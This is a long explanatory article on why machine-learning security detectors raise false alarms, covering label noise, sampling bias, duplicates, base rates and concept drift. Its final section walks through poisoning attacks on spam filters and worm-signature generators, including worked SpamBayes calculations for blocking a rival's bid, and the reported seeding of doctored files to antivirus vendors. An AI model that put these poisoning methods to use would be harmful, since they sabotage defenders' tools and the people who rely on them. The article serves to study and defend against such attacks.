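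The most thorough study of that decision is *Measuring and modeling the label dynamics of online anti-malware engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), which surveyed 115 academic papers that used VirusTotal and tracked the verdicts on more than 14,000 files daily for a year. It confirmed that engines disagree and revise their verdicts. It also found that requiring a minimum number of engines to flag a file made labels more stable, if the number was well chosen. Relying on a few hand-picked "trusted" engines did not always work well. Some groups of engines gave strongly correlated verdicts, so builders should not count them as independent votes.

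The last finding matters most for false positives. Suppose 60 engines each wrongly flag 0.5% of harmless files, independently of one another. At least one engine would then flag about 26% of harmless files, at least two would flag about 4%, and five or more would flag only about 1 in 70,000, so a cutoff of five votes would be very safe. But if five of the engines copy the same source, one mistake there produces five votes, and at least 1 in 200 harmless files gets a malicious label. These errors are also concentrated on files that resemble the faulty signature, the pattern that does the most harm.

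A high cutoff has the opposite weakness. It labels malware benign when only a few engines recognise it, which happens most with new malware. According to Haque and colleagues, vendors can take weeks to agree on a newly discovered variant, so a builder who collects labels on the first day gets wrong "benign" labels mostly on the files customers most need the detector to catch.

The macro study used a rule that partly avoids both problems. It labelled a document malicious if at least five vendors flagged it, and benign only if none did and the document had first appeared on VirusTotal at least a month earlier. The rule produced 449,535 malicious and 651,872 benign samples. Documents flagged by one to four vendors received neither label. Leaving such files out makes the labels cleaner but also removes many of the ambiguous cases a detector will meet in use. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection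 Is Far From a Solved Problem* reports that borderline samples are frequent on customers' machines.

None of this gives an overall error rate for antivirus labels. When engines disagree about a file, some of their verdicts are wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which ones. Even when all engines agree, the label can be wrong.

### Errors in intrusion and vulnerability datasets

Labels in intrusion datasets can be wrong even though the makers usually stage the attacks and know when each one ran. CICIDS2017, one of the most widely used of these datasets, is a recording of staged attacks and simulated office traffic. A program groups the recorded packets into flows, each covering one connection, and computes the features a detector learns from. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) found faults at every stage: generating the traffic, building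 the flows, extracting the features and attaching the labels. They reconstructed or relabelled more than 20% of the original traffic traces. That figure includes flows whose contents were wrong, so it is not a rate of wrong labels.

A programming error can become label noise. Two computers normally close a TCP connection, the standard type of internet connection, by each sending a FIN ("finish") packet. The original program, before Engelen and colleagues changed it, ended the flow at the first FIN packet, so the remaining packets could form a second flow. If that flow belonged to an attack and the labels were assigned by address and time, it was also labelled as an attack, although it looked like the end of any ordinary connection. A detector cannot learn anything useful from such a flow, and it may learn to flag the end of ordinary connections.

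Liu, Engelen and colleagues (2022), in *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets*, extended the review to the successor dataset, CSE-CIC-IDS2018. They reported many more errors in how its makers staged attacks, computed features and assigned labels, and they published a corrected version. Another paper, *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset and the significant differences in detection performances it makes*, found duplicated and misordered packets as well as attacks without an attack label.

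The machine-learning models that Engelen and colleagues tested scored significantly better on the corrected CICIDS2017. Some of the improvement may come from better training and some from more accurate scoring, because researchers normally take training and test examples from the same dataset. If an attack in the test set is labelled "benign", detecting it counts as a false positive. Suppose a test set has 100,000 flows labelled benign, 100 of which are really attacks, and a detector catches 80 of these while wrongly flagging 10 harmless flows. Its published false-positive rate would be about nine times the true rate. Some of the false positives reported in older papers are probably correct detections of this kind. Researchers also still use these datasets as a clean starting point. Zhao and colleagues, for example, add artificial noise to three datasets, including CSE-CIC-IDS2018. An experiment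 that adds 10% noise to the original release starts from labels that already contain an unknown number of errors.

Correction had the opposite effect on detectors of software vulnerabilities, which examine source code for flaws an attacker could exploit. Builders commonly collect training examples from security fixes and label every function changed in a fix "vulnerable". But programmers often tidy other code in the same change, so harmless functions get the label too. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined four datasets and found that between 20% and 71% of the "vulnerable" labels in those drawn from real software were inaccurate. Between 17% and 99% of the entries were duplicates.

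In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built PrimeVul, a dataset with stricter labelling rules, removed duplicates, and tested models only on code newer than the training data. A 7-billion-parameter language model that scored an F1 of 68% on BigVul, an older dataset, scored 3% on PrimeVul. Wrong labels can account for only part of that drop. Duplicates let a model recall answers it saw in training, including wrong answers that the test counts as right, and the split by date makes the task harder whatever the labels. Ding and colleagues also proposed judging models by the share of vulnerabilities they miss when the false-positive rate is at most 0.5%, which avoids the ambiguity of comparing detectors at different thresholds.

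Cleaner labels raised scores in one field and lowered them in the other, so a high score on a noisy dataset is not evidence that its labels are good. Erratic labeling errors lower a good detector's score, but if the errors follow a pattern that also appears in the test set, a detector can score well by learning them.

### Experiments that report false positives

Few experiments vary the amount of label noise in a security detector's training data and report the false-positive rate. Most report F1 or a similar summary instead. Zhao and colleagues, for example, mislabelled 10% to 50% of the examples of new attacks and found that filtering out suspect examples improved F1 on those attacks by up to 52% compared with no filtering. They also report partial AUC, which summarises the detection rate over a limited range of false-positive rates. The large improvement confirms that label noise in small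 samples does a lot of harm, but neither measure shows how many extra false alarms an analyst would face.

Haque and colleagues do report it. They trained CITADEL, an Android malware detector that asks analysts to label selected new samples, on a dataset called APIGraph, and randomly flipped a growing share of the labels. The last column below applies the precision formula to their results, assuming that 1 app in 1,000 is malicious:

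| Labels flipped | False-positive rate | Malware missed | F1 | Precision at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% | 8.4% | 93.5% | 18.6% |
| 10% | 0.4% | 12.4% | 91.3% | 18.0% |
| 20% | 0.9% | 14.0% | 87.8% | 8.7% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 15.5% | 84.8% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 2.5% | 17.0% | 81.5% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 4.3% | 18.4% | 78.1% | 1.9% |
| 70% | 9.8% | 21.5% | 74.3% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 13.1% | 16.6% | 70.0% | 0.6% |

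With 10% label noise, misses rose by about half and false alarms did not measurably increase. At 20% the false-positive rate had more than doubled, and at 50% it had risen about tenfold. F1 barely reflects this increase. It fell by only a sixth between no noise and 50% noise, while precision at a realistic base rate fell by nine tenths.

The experiment did not hold the detection rate fixed, but this makes little difference to the conclusion for noise up to 70%. Both error rates were worse than with clean labels, so the noise did more than shift the threshold. To catch as much malware as a detector trained on clean labels, the noisy detector would need a lower threshold, and its false-positive rate would then be at least as high as the one in the table. The simple formula predicts no change for equal noise and a threshold of 0.5, which is usual for a network that chooses between two classes.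 Limited data and memorised errors are the most likely reasons that the results differed from this prediction.

The rows above 50% are harder to take at face value. A detector trained with 90% of its labels flipped should call most malware benign and most harmless apps malicious, yet CITADEL still caught 83% of the malware. Either it also received correct labels, perhaps for the samples it sent to analysts during operation, or the noise rate isn't the share of labels that were wrong. In both cases, the true noise at each step would be lower than the first column suggests, and a given amount of noise would do more harm than the table implies.

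The experiment also flipped labels at random in one dataset, whereas real errors cluster in particular kinds of file. Its false-positive rates were rounded to a tenth of a percentage point, which is too coarse to show a rise as small as the one in Axelsson's example. The effect of small amounts of realistic noise on such low false-positive rates remains largely unmeasured.

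## What missing and outdated data do to a detector

A detector can make many mistakes even when every label in its training set is correct. The examples may leave out software that customers use, contain far more malware than customers encounter, or date from a time when programs looked different. Ordinary testing often fails to reveal these problems because the test set usually comes from the same collection and shares them.

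### Harmless software missing from the data

Suppose a company tests a malware detector on a large set of harmless files and measures a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Its customers also use remote-support programs, which let a technician control someone else's computer, and the company never collected any harmless ones. These programs make up 2% of the harmless files in use. The detector flags 5% of them, because every remote-control program in its training set was malicious. Its false-positive rate in use is

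$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 5\% = 0.198\%$$

or about twice the tested figure. Half of the false alarms now come from a fiftieth of the files. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious and the detector catches 90% of malware, precision falls from 47% to 31%.

More generally, if the missing kind makes up a share $w$ of harmless files and the detector flags it at a rate $g$, the false-positive rate changes from $f$ to $(1-w)f + wg$. The rate rises only if $g$ is greater than $f$, so a gap in the data does no harm if the detector handles the missing software well. A larger test set from the same collection would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.1%. The average also hides differences between customers. At an IT support firm where remote-support programs make up 30% of harmless files, the rate would be about 1.6%, almost 16 times the tested figure.

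Gaps in the malicious training examples mostly cause missed threats. A detector trained without examples of a certain ransomware family may fail to recognise it, but this gap should not cause it to flag harmless files.

Labelling rules can also create gaps in the data. Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) built *EMBER2024*, a public dataset of 3.2 million files from VirusTotal. Like the builders of the macro dataset, they discarded files that only a few antivirus engines flagged. The training and test sets therefore both lack these files, which probably include some of the harmless files most likely to cause false alarms.

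In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) advise against removing uncertain items from test data. They class this as a form of sampling bias, which means that the collected data does not represent what the detector will meet in use. They looked for ten common mistakes in 30 papers from four leading security conferences and found sampling bias at least partly present in 90% of the papers, more often than any other mistake. Every paper had at least three of the ten, and the papers discussed only 22% of the instances of these mistakes. The 90% is not an estimate for the whole field, because the researchers picked the papers as representative examples, not at random. It also does not show how far off the reported false-positive rates were.

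The review covers work from the decade before 2020, but its list is still in use, and *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) recommends reading it before designing an experiment. Research on sorting alerts has a related weakness. Ndichu and colleagues found that only a small share of their 87 core studies had evidence from working SOCs, and they list performance across organisations as an open problem.

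### Malicious and harmless examples from different places

Sampling bias does more damage when benign and malicious samples come from different sources, because a detector can then learn to recognise the source. Arp and colleagues showed this with AndroZoo, a large archive of Android apps. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those flagged by at least ten antivirus engines come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who samples both classes without checking where the apps came from will therefore get mostly Google Play apps in the benign class and mostly Chinese-store apps in the malicious class.

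To measure the effect, they combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese stores. They then replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play and repeated the experiment. They used two published sets of features, Drebin and OPSEQS, and reported precision and detection rates. With ten benign apps to each malicious one, those figures imply the following error rates:

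| Features | Source of the malware | False-positive rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | Chinese stores | 0.3% | 3.6% |
| Drebin | Google Play | 0.6% | 15.4% |
| OPSEQS | Chinese stores | 1.9% | 11.7% |
| OPSEQS | Google Play | 3.0% | 26.6% |

Both kinds of error were higher when all the apps came from one store, but Drebin's accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the web address play.google.com, which has nothing to do with whether an app is harmful.

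The experiment trained and tested each detector on the same mixture, so it shows how much the mixed sources inflated the results, but not how a detector trained on mixed sources would perform elsewhere. Such a detector might flag a harmless app from a Chinese store because the app lacks the address it associates with harmless apps. It might also miss malware on Google Play if the malware contains that address.

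A recording of an attack can offer a similar shortcut. Arp and colleagues examined traffic from a small network of three PCs and nine smart devices during an infection with Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. The attack begins after 74 minutes, when the number of packets changes sharply and harmless activity seems to stop. A simple rule that only counted packets in ten-second windows caught 99.6% of the malicious packets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while Kitsune, a detector built from several neural networks, caught 88.2% at the same rate. The researchers did not claim that the rule would work on a real network. A large backup or a video call could also change the number of packets, and the recording has too little variety in its harmless traffic to show how often the rule would flag them.

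### Copies shared by the training and test sets

Duplicates can make malware detectors, like vulnerability detectors, look better in tests than they are. Suppose half of the harmless test files are near-copies of training files, and the detector never flags these but flags 0.2% of the rest. Its false-positive rate in the test is 0.1%. If only a tenth of the harmless files on customers' computers resemble training files, the rate there is 0.18%. The test also overstates the detection rate. With the same shares of near-copies among malware, a detector that catches 99% of near-copies and 70% of other malware would catch 84.5% in the test but about 73% on customers' computers.

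Joyce and colleagues removed near-copies using a type of fingerprint that stays similar when a file changes slightly. They discarded a file if its fingerprint was close to the fingerprint of a file they had already chosen from the same week. They did not compare files between weeks, so a test file can still closely resemble a training file from an earlier week.

Removing every near-copy would not make a test realistic either. New malware is often a slightly altered version of old malware, and one popular program may run on millions of computers. A test that counts each program once measures the share of distinct programs that a detector flags. But the number of alerts depends on how many computers run each flagged program, so wrongly flagging one popular program can cause more alerts than wrongly flagging a hundred obscure ones.

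### Unrealistic proportions of malware

A test set with too much malware inflates precision, as the comparison with Axelsson's site showed, and therefore F1. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) showed how much this can distort published results by testing two Android detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, on apps from 2014 to 2016. With 90% malware in both training and testing, and apps from all three years mixed, the detectors reached F1 scores of 0.98 and 0.97. With 10% malware, the scores were 0.91 and 0.83.

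Pendlebury and colleagues chose a malware share of 10% because estimates for Android apps ranged from 6% to 18.8%. Base rates in network monitoring are far lower. The realistic share varies between security tasks, and a test set with mostly malware is not always wrong. Pendlebury and colleagues cite research in which most of the files in records of software downloads were malicious.

The share of malware in the training set, by contrast, changes the detector's decisions. Call this share $\pi_t$ and the share in use $\pi$. If malicious and harmless files otherwise look the same in both settings, a well-fitted model overstates the odds that a file is malicious by the factor

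$$\frac{\pi_t / (1-\pi_t)}{\pi / (1-\pi)}$$

For example, suppose a model trained on equal numbers of malicious and harmless files gives a file a score of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1 that it is malicious. If 10% of files in use are malicious, the correct odds are 4 to 9, a probability of 31%. If only 1 in 1,000 is malicious, the probability is 0.4%. A detector with a threshold of 50% would still flag the file, because its score stays at 80%. Too much malware in training therefore causes more false alarms and fewer misses, and too little does the reverse.

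Pendlebury and colleagues measured this trade-off. They trained three detectors on apps from 2014, with different shares of malware, and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016, of which about 10% were malicious:

| Detector | Malware in training | False positives | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 10% | 965 | 3,851 |
| Drebin | 25% | 2,156 | 2,815 |
| Drebin | 50% | 3,728 | 1,793 |
| Neural network with Drebin's features | 10% | 968 | 3,291 |
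| Neural network with Drebin's features | 25% | 2,284 | 2,346 |
| MaMaDroid | 10% | 274 | 5,689 |
| MaMaDroid | 50% | 4,160 | 2,689 |

Raising the share of malware in the training data from 10% to 50% nearly quadrupled Drebin's false positives and multiplied MaMaDroid's by 15. The formula probably doesn't fully explain this. The researchers raised the share by discarding harmless apps, about eight in nine of them to reach 50%, so the detectors were also trained on less varied harmless apps. Moving the threshold can correct the odds, as with simple label noise, but Pendlebury and colleagues point out that retraining with a different share of malware also changes the shape of the boundary between the classes, which moving the threshold cannot do.

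Using the true proportions in training also has a drawback when attacks are very rare. Machine-learning researchers call a large difference in class sizes "class imbalance". Teuwen, Baggen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance*, studied its effect on DeepCASE, a system that sorts alerts for analysts. They used 24.5 million alerts that a SOC had collected at an educational institution over five weeks. None of the alerts belonged to a real incident, so they replayed ten successful attacks, which added 616 alerts, or about 1 in 40,000.

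DeepCASE groups similar sequences of alerts into clusters. Analysts examine a sample from each cluster, and DeepCASE gives the whole cluster the label of the riskiest sequence in the sample. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 sequences, one of which belongs to an attack, and an analyst examines ten. The sample has a 99% chance of leaving out the attack, in which case the analyst dismisses the whole cluster. If the sample includes the attack, DeepCASE also escalates the 999 harmless sequences. An imbalance between harmless and malicious sequences can therefore cause misses in one cluster and false alarms in another.

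Teuwen and colleagues found that greater imbalance worsened both DeepCASE's classifications and its explanations for them. Switching off noisy detection rules reduced the imbalance and seemed to help. The researchers had copied some attack examples from the test set into the training set so that DeepCASE had attacks to learn from. They acknowledge this may have inflated its scores, so the results are useful for comparing levels of imbalance but not for predicting performance in a working SOC.

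### Training data that has aged

Concept drift is change over time in what malicious or harmless items look like. Ten-fold cross-validation, a common way of testing detectors, hides it. Researchers divide a dataset at random into ten parts, then test the detector on each part after training it on the other nine. If the data covers several years, the detector trains on some files newer than those it is tested on. It may learn from a 2016 version of a malware family and then be scored on recognising the 2015 version.

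TESSERACT sets three rules to prevent this. Every training file must be older than every test file, the malicious and harmless files in each test period must come from the same dates, and the test set must contain a realistic share of malware. Without the second rule, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones, for example by whether they use a recently added Android function.

With 10% malware throughout, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from the next two years reduced Drebin's F1 from 0.91 to 0.58 and MaMaDroid's from 0.83 to 0.32. The first row for each detector in the table above comes from these time-ordered tests. Missed malware made up 80% of Drebin's errors and 95% of MaMaDroid's, even though harmless apps outnumbered malicious ones by about nine to one. The paper does not give matching counts for the random split, so it does not show whether false positives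 also rose.

When Pendlebury and colleagues retrained the detectors every month on all the new apps, correctly labeled, the average F1 over the two years rose from 0.58 to 0.82 for Drebin and from 0.32 to 0.68 for MaMaDroid. This is good evidence that most of the loss came from outdated training data. An extended version of the study, *TESSERACT* (2024), warns that even retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

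A more recent dataset covers a much longer period and separates the two kinds of error. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, a different paper from the one on CITADEL, collected just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, leaving out 2015. They trained four detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. For comparison, they trained the same four on 2012 apps from the older APIGraph dataset. The table shows two of the detectors, LightGBM (which combines many decision trees) and a neural network:

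| Dataset and detector | Test period | False-positive rate | Malware missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMDA, LightGBM | 2013–2014 | 2.69% | 1.7% |
| | 2016–2017 | 1.85% | 50.5% |
| | 2018–2025 | 1.30% | 64.1% |
| LAMDA, neural network | 2013–2014 | 2.58% | 2.5% |
| | 2016–2017 | 3.98% | 52.0% |
| | 2018–2025 | 1.14% | 64.4% |
| APIGraph, LightGBM | 2013 | 0.33% | 22.4% |
| | 2014 | 0.48% | 47.7% |
| | 2015–2018 | 0.61% | 45.0% |
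| APIGraph, neural network | 2013 | 0.67% | 20.3% |
| | 2014 | 1.87% | 38.8% |
| | 2015–2018 | 1.40% | 46.5% |

Misses rose steeply in both datasets, but false positives fell in one and rose in the other. On LAMDA, all four detectors had a lower false-positive rate in the last period than in the first, although two of them had a higher one in between. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps change less than malware does. On APIGraph, the false-positive rate roughly doubled for all four detectors between the first and last periods. That increase was small compared with the rise in misses, but if 1 app in 1,000 were malicious, the two together would cut LightGBM's precision from 19% to 8%.

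The fall in false positives on LAMDA did not make alerts more trustworthy. At the same base rate, LightGBM's precision would drop from 3.5% to 2.7%, because the detector lost true alerts faster than false ones. It also got worse at ranking apps. The chance that a random malicious app scored higher than a random harmless one fell from 99.6% to 78%. Lowering the threshold to catch the missed malware would therefore produce many more false alarms than the detector gave when it was new. These figures are averages over years that differed widely, and LAMDA has a much larger share of malware than most customers would meet.

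Misses dominate, plausibly because a supervised detector flags what resembles the malware in its training set, so new malware with none of the old signs passes as benign. An anomaly detector should instead raise more false alarms as harmless changes accumulate, until its owner updates its model of normal behaviour. The claim that outdated data causes false positives therefore fits anomaly detectors better than the kind of malware detector tested here.

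Drift may be hardly visible over a few weeks. Joyce and colleagues trained LightGBM on a year of files from EMBER2024 and tested it on the following 12 weeks. It caught 94.5% of malware at a false-positive rate of 1%, and they concluded that their features withstand small changes over time. Near-copies of files from earlier weeks may have raised the detection rate. The result also doesn't show whether false positives rose, because the researchers measured detection at the threshold that produced a 1% false-positive rate on the test files. A company has to set its threshold in advance, and its false-positive rate may then drift from the target.

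They also reported that the detector did worse on 2,709 files from malware families missing from the training set. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when malware becomes rarer, and this test set had 303,000 harmless files, over 100 for each malicious one. Even if the detector still caught 94.5% of the new malware at a 1% false-positive rate, its precision would be only 46%, compared with 99% on the full test set, which had equal numbers of malicious and harmless files. A second result used a measure that doesn't depend on the share of malware, the chance that the detector ranks a malicious file above a harmless one. That chance fell from 99.7% to 95.4% on 6,315 malicious files that no antivirus engine had detected at first.

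Regular updates do not always stop the decline. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested ten Android detectors that received between 50 and 400 newly labelled apps each month. Their main dataset runs from 2021 to 2024 and has nine harmless apps for every malicious one. Both classes come from the same store, which avoids the shortcut that Arp and colleagues found. Monthly F1 declined for every detector at every labelling budget. But when they tested some of the methods on other datasets, F1 declined mildly on one and did not decline on two, including APIGraph. How fast a detector ages depends heavily on the data, so a rate measured on one dataset may not apply to another.

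## Poisoning that makes a detector flag harmless files and messages

Wrong labels, gaps in the data and old examples cause false alarms by accident, but an attacker can also cause them on purpose by making features of harmless items appear in training examples labelled malicious. Most people who attack a security tool want it to miss something, and false alarms can lead to misses. False alarms can also do damage of their own.

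### What an attacker gains from false alarms

A spammer may poison a spam filter to cause false positives, so that it blocks too much legitimate mail for its owner to rely on it. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) point out in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that the owner then has to switch the filter off or keep searching the spam folder for real messages, and sees more spam either way. The spammer profits when people read that spam.

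An intruder may poison a detector to hide among its false alarms. Suppose analysts receive 250 alerts a day and have time to investigate 200. If they choose at random, they have an 80% chance of investigating the one about the intrusion. If poisoning raises the total to 2,000 alerts, the chance falls to 10%. The drop would be smaller if analysts had reliable severity scores to help them choose. An intruder could also flood the analysts with decoy traffic, but he would have to keep sending it, and the SOC could block its source. A successful poisoning attack avoids both problems because the organisation's own harmless activity then sets off the alarms.

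Other attackers want to harm a particular victim. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a company that poisons a customer's spam filter so that it blocks rival bids for a contract. A software firm can lose sales if antivirus products flag its installer, and an antivirus vendor can lose customers if its product deletes harmless files.

An attacker who wants a filter's owner to abandon it must cause so many false alarms that any test would reveal them. Defaming one program takes only a single persistent false alarm, which can go unnoticed in an average false positive rate.

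### How ordinary words become signs of spam

An attacker rarely controls the harmless examples in a training set, but he can cause false positives by getting harmless features into the malicious examples. A spammer can put ordinary words into real spam, like "meeting" in the toy filter, and the spam label is still correct. Someone who wants to discredit a program can add something to a harmless file that makes antivirus engines call it malware, so the file is mislabeled. In both cases the detector counts the harmless features as evidence of an attack.

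SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, makes the effect easy to calculate. It starts by comparing how common a word $w$ is in spam and in legitimate mail:

$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

Here $N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers that contain the word. A word that occurs in only a few messages is weak evidence, so SpamBayes pulls its score towards a default value $x$:

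$$f(w) = \frac{s\,x + N(w)\,P(w)}{s + N(w)}$$

$N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, and $s$ sets how strong the pull is. Suppose $x$ is 0.5, $s$ is 1, and the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind. An attacker sends 101 spam messages, each containing every word in the table below. The owner correctly labels them as spam and retrains the filter.

| Word | Legitimate messages with it | Spam with it before the attack | Score before | Score after |
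|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | 1,000 | 100 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| "tender" | 20 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.83 |
| Name of a new bidder | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.995 |

The common word's spam score hardly changes, because 1,000 legitimate messages outweigh the attack. The rare word becomes a sign of spam, and the name that was new to the filter becomes an almost conclusive sign.

To judge a whole message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words with the most extreme scores and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them with Fisher's method, a statistical technique for pooling independent pieces of evidence:

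$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}, \qquad H = 1 - \chi^2_{2n}\Big(-2\sum_w \ln f(w)\Big)$$

where $n$ is the number of words counted and $\chi^2_{2n}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $2n$ degrees of freedom. $S$ is the same expression with $1 - f(w)$ in place of $f(w)$. $H$ is close to 1 when the words look like spam, and $S$ is close to 1 when they look legitimate. By default, a message with a score above 0.9 is spam, one at 0.15 or below is legitimate, and anything in between is "unsure".

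Now a genuine bid arrives. The only words in it that affect its score are "Thursday", "tender", the new bidder's name and the name of its product. The filter had not seen either name until the attacker included it. SpamBayes would have ignored both names before the attack and scored the message 0.01, but it now scores the message 0.93 and files it as spam.

### The attacks on SpamBayes

Nelson and colleagues tested this kind of poisoning on a public collection of 92,189 emails based on the archive of the energy company Enron. They assumed that the attacker could write the body of a message but not its headers. They also assumed that the owner always labelled the attacker's messages as spam, so every label in the poisoned training set was correct.

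The researchers' "dictionary attack" assumes the attacker knows only the language of the victim's email. Each attack message contains either an English dictionary of 98,568 words or the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. The researchers started with 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. Adding 101 messages with the Usenet list, 1% of the new total, made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings. When the researchers simulated an attacker who could include every possible word, the filter soon labelled all legitimate mail as spam. The attacks barely changed how it classified actual spam.

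The 1% figure is a share of messages, not words. When the Usenet attack made up 2% of the messages, it contained 6.4 times as many words as the original training set, so the attacker supplied about 86% of the words in the poisoned set. An owner who checked message length would almost certainly notice this. Nelson and colleagues suggest that an attacker could adapt to such checks, but they did not test smaller messages.

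Spam padded only to evade a filter can also make the filter flag harmless messages, though to a lesser extent. In 2004, Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam, which lowered their filter's precision from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

The "focused attack" of Nelson and colleagues blocks one expected message, such as a rival's bid. The attacker guesses some of the message's words and sends spam that contains them. The researchers tested it with an inbox of 5,000 messages and 20 randomly chosen targets. With 300 attack messages (6% of the inbox, though the paper says 16%), guessing 30% of a target's words changed the classification of 60% of the targets to spam or "unsure". With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. A poor guess can still work because the scores of the guessed words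 rise a lot, while the scores of the other words fall only slightly.

A user would soon notice the dictionary attack, but the focused attack is much harder to notice because the victim may not know the missing message existed. The focused attack also requires the attacker to know more, and it was tested on only 20 targets, too few to measure its success rates precisely. SpamBayes relied entirely on its learned score, so filters like SpamAssassin, which combine such a score with other components, may be less vulnerable.

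### Worm signatures that block ordinary traffic

Researchers found the same weakness in programs that automatically write signatures for computer worms. Such a program collects a pool of suspicious network traffic and a pool of ordinary traffic, then looks for byte sequences that distinguish them. Perdisci and colleagues attacked Polygraph, one such program, by getting traffic that did not come from a worm into the suspicious pool. Newsome, Karp and Song (2006) observed in *Paragraph* that selecting suspicious traffic more accurately would stop that attack but not their own, because all their samples came from a worm and were correctly labeled.

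In one version of the attack, the worm carries byte sequences that are also common in ordinary traffic. Polygraph then cannot find a signature that catches the worm without flagging ordinary traffic, so it produces false positives, misses or both. In another version, early copies of the worm carry irrelevant sequences that the signature comes to depend on. Later copies omit those sequences, so Polygraph misses them. In an optimistic scenario for the defender, a worm infected 33% of vulnerable computers when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

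Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, made a signature generator called Autograph block legitimate traffic. According to Nelson and colleagues, the attacker's computer first behaves suspiciously enough for Autograph to collect its traffic. The computer then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests, and Autograph writes a rule that blocks those requests.

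Chung and Mok (2007) argued that testing each new rule on a recording of normal traffic fails as a remedy when normal traffic has certain common characteristics, and they devised two attacks that such a test cannot stop. One likely gap is that a recording cannot contain requests for pages that a company publishes later.

### Copied antivirus verdicts and the Kaspersky allegations

Antivirus vendors exchange malware samples and look at one another's verdicts. If they copy verdicts without checking them, one wrong label can spread to many products. In 2009, a German computer magazine created a harmless file, asked the antivirus company Kaspersky to flag it, and uploaded it to VirusTotal. Some months later, more than 20 scanners there flagged the file, according to *On the way to better testing*, an article on Kaspersky's research site, Securelist.

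Kaspersky repeated the test with 20 harmless files for a press event in January 2010. It added false detections for ten of them and uploaded all 20. After ten days, other vendors flagged all ten of those files, and as many as 14 flagged the same one. Kaspersky acknowledged that aggressive heuristics, rules that flag anything resembling malware, probably caused some of these verdicts. Results for the ten files that Kaspersky had not flagged could have shown how many, but the article does not report them separately.

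Kaspersky's competitor ESET objected to how Kaspersky presented the test. WeLiveSecurity's *Kaspersky, Virus Total and unacceptable shortcuts* (2010), by ESET's research team, reported that several vendors had flagged only one or two of the files, and that at least two products had since flagged a new, trivial "hello world" program built with the same compiler and settings as the test files. ESET suspected that a vendor had written a rule for that compiler because of the false detections. If so, the test had created false positives for files that nobody had uploaded. The two companies later agreed, in Securelist's *Cascading false positives*, that multi-engine scans should not replace examining samples.

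Dr.Web, another Russian vendor, ran a similar test. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that the company had sent slightly modified harmless files to a testing laboratory and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged the files immediately, and about half of all products flagged them a week later, although Dr.Web had never flagged them itself.

In August 2015, Reuters reported claims by two anonymous former Kaspersky employees that the company had tried for more than ten years to make rivals' products flag harmless files. The article appeared on iTnews as *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said that the targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and that engineers took a common, important program, inserted malicious-looking code and sent the altered file anonymously to VirusTotal. If a rival's product learned to flag the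 altered file, it might also flag the original.

Someone was using this technique. Dennis Batchelder, Microsoft's head of anti-malware research, told Reuters that in March 2013 many customers complained that Microsoft's antivirus program had quarantined printer software. After about six hours, he found that the software closely resembled a file Microsoft had already classified as malicious, which someone had made by adding bad code to a legitimate file. Over the following months, his team found thousands of harmless files altered in the same way. Avast found altered network drivers in several language versions, and AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year until early 2013.

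The attackers remain unidentified. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case, and Avast's chief operating officer suspected malware writers who wanted some fun. Kaspersky (2015) denied ever running a secret campaign against competitors. It said it had also been a victim in 2012, and that leading vendors had met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks.

Two weeks later, Reuters described emails from 2009 in an article that The Moscow Times published as *Russia's Kaspersky Threatened to 'Rub Out' Rival, E-mail Shows*. In one email, the company's co-founder Eugene Kaspersky apparently wrote of wanting to "smack them with their falses", meaning false positives at AVG. According to another, a similar operation in China in 2002 and 2003 had helped the company there. The emails do not confirm that anyone attacked AVG. In its reply, Kaspersky (2015) said the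 emails might not be legitimate and repeated its denial. Sharov, though a competitor, also doubted that Kaspersky had deliberately attacked other firms.

There is much stronger evidence that attackers can cause false positives through shared samples than that any particular attacker did so. Several companies independently described the same kind of file, and the effect on customers' computers was real. However, these accounts do not establish that any vendor had trained a machine-learning model on the doctored files. The Microsoft case could have involved a simpler program that compares new files with known malware.

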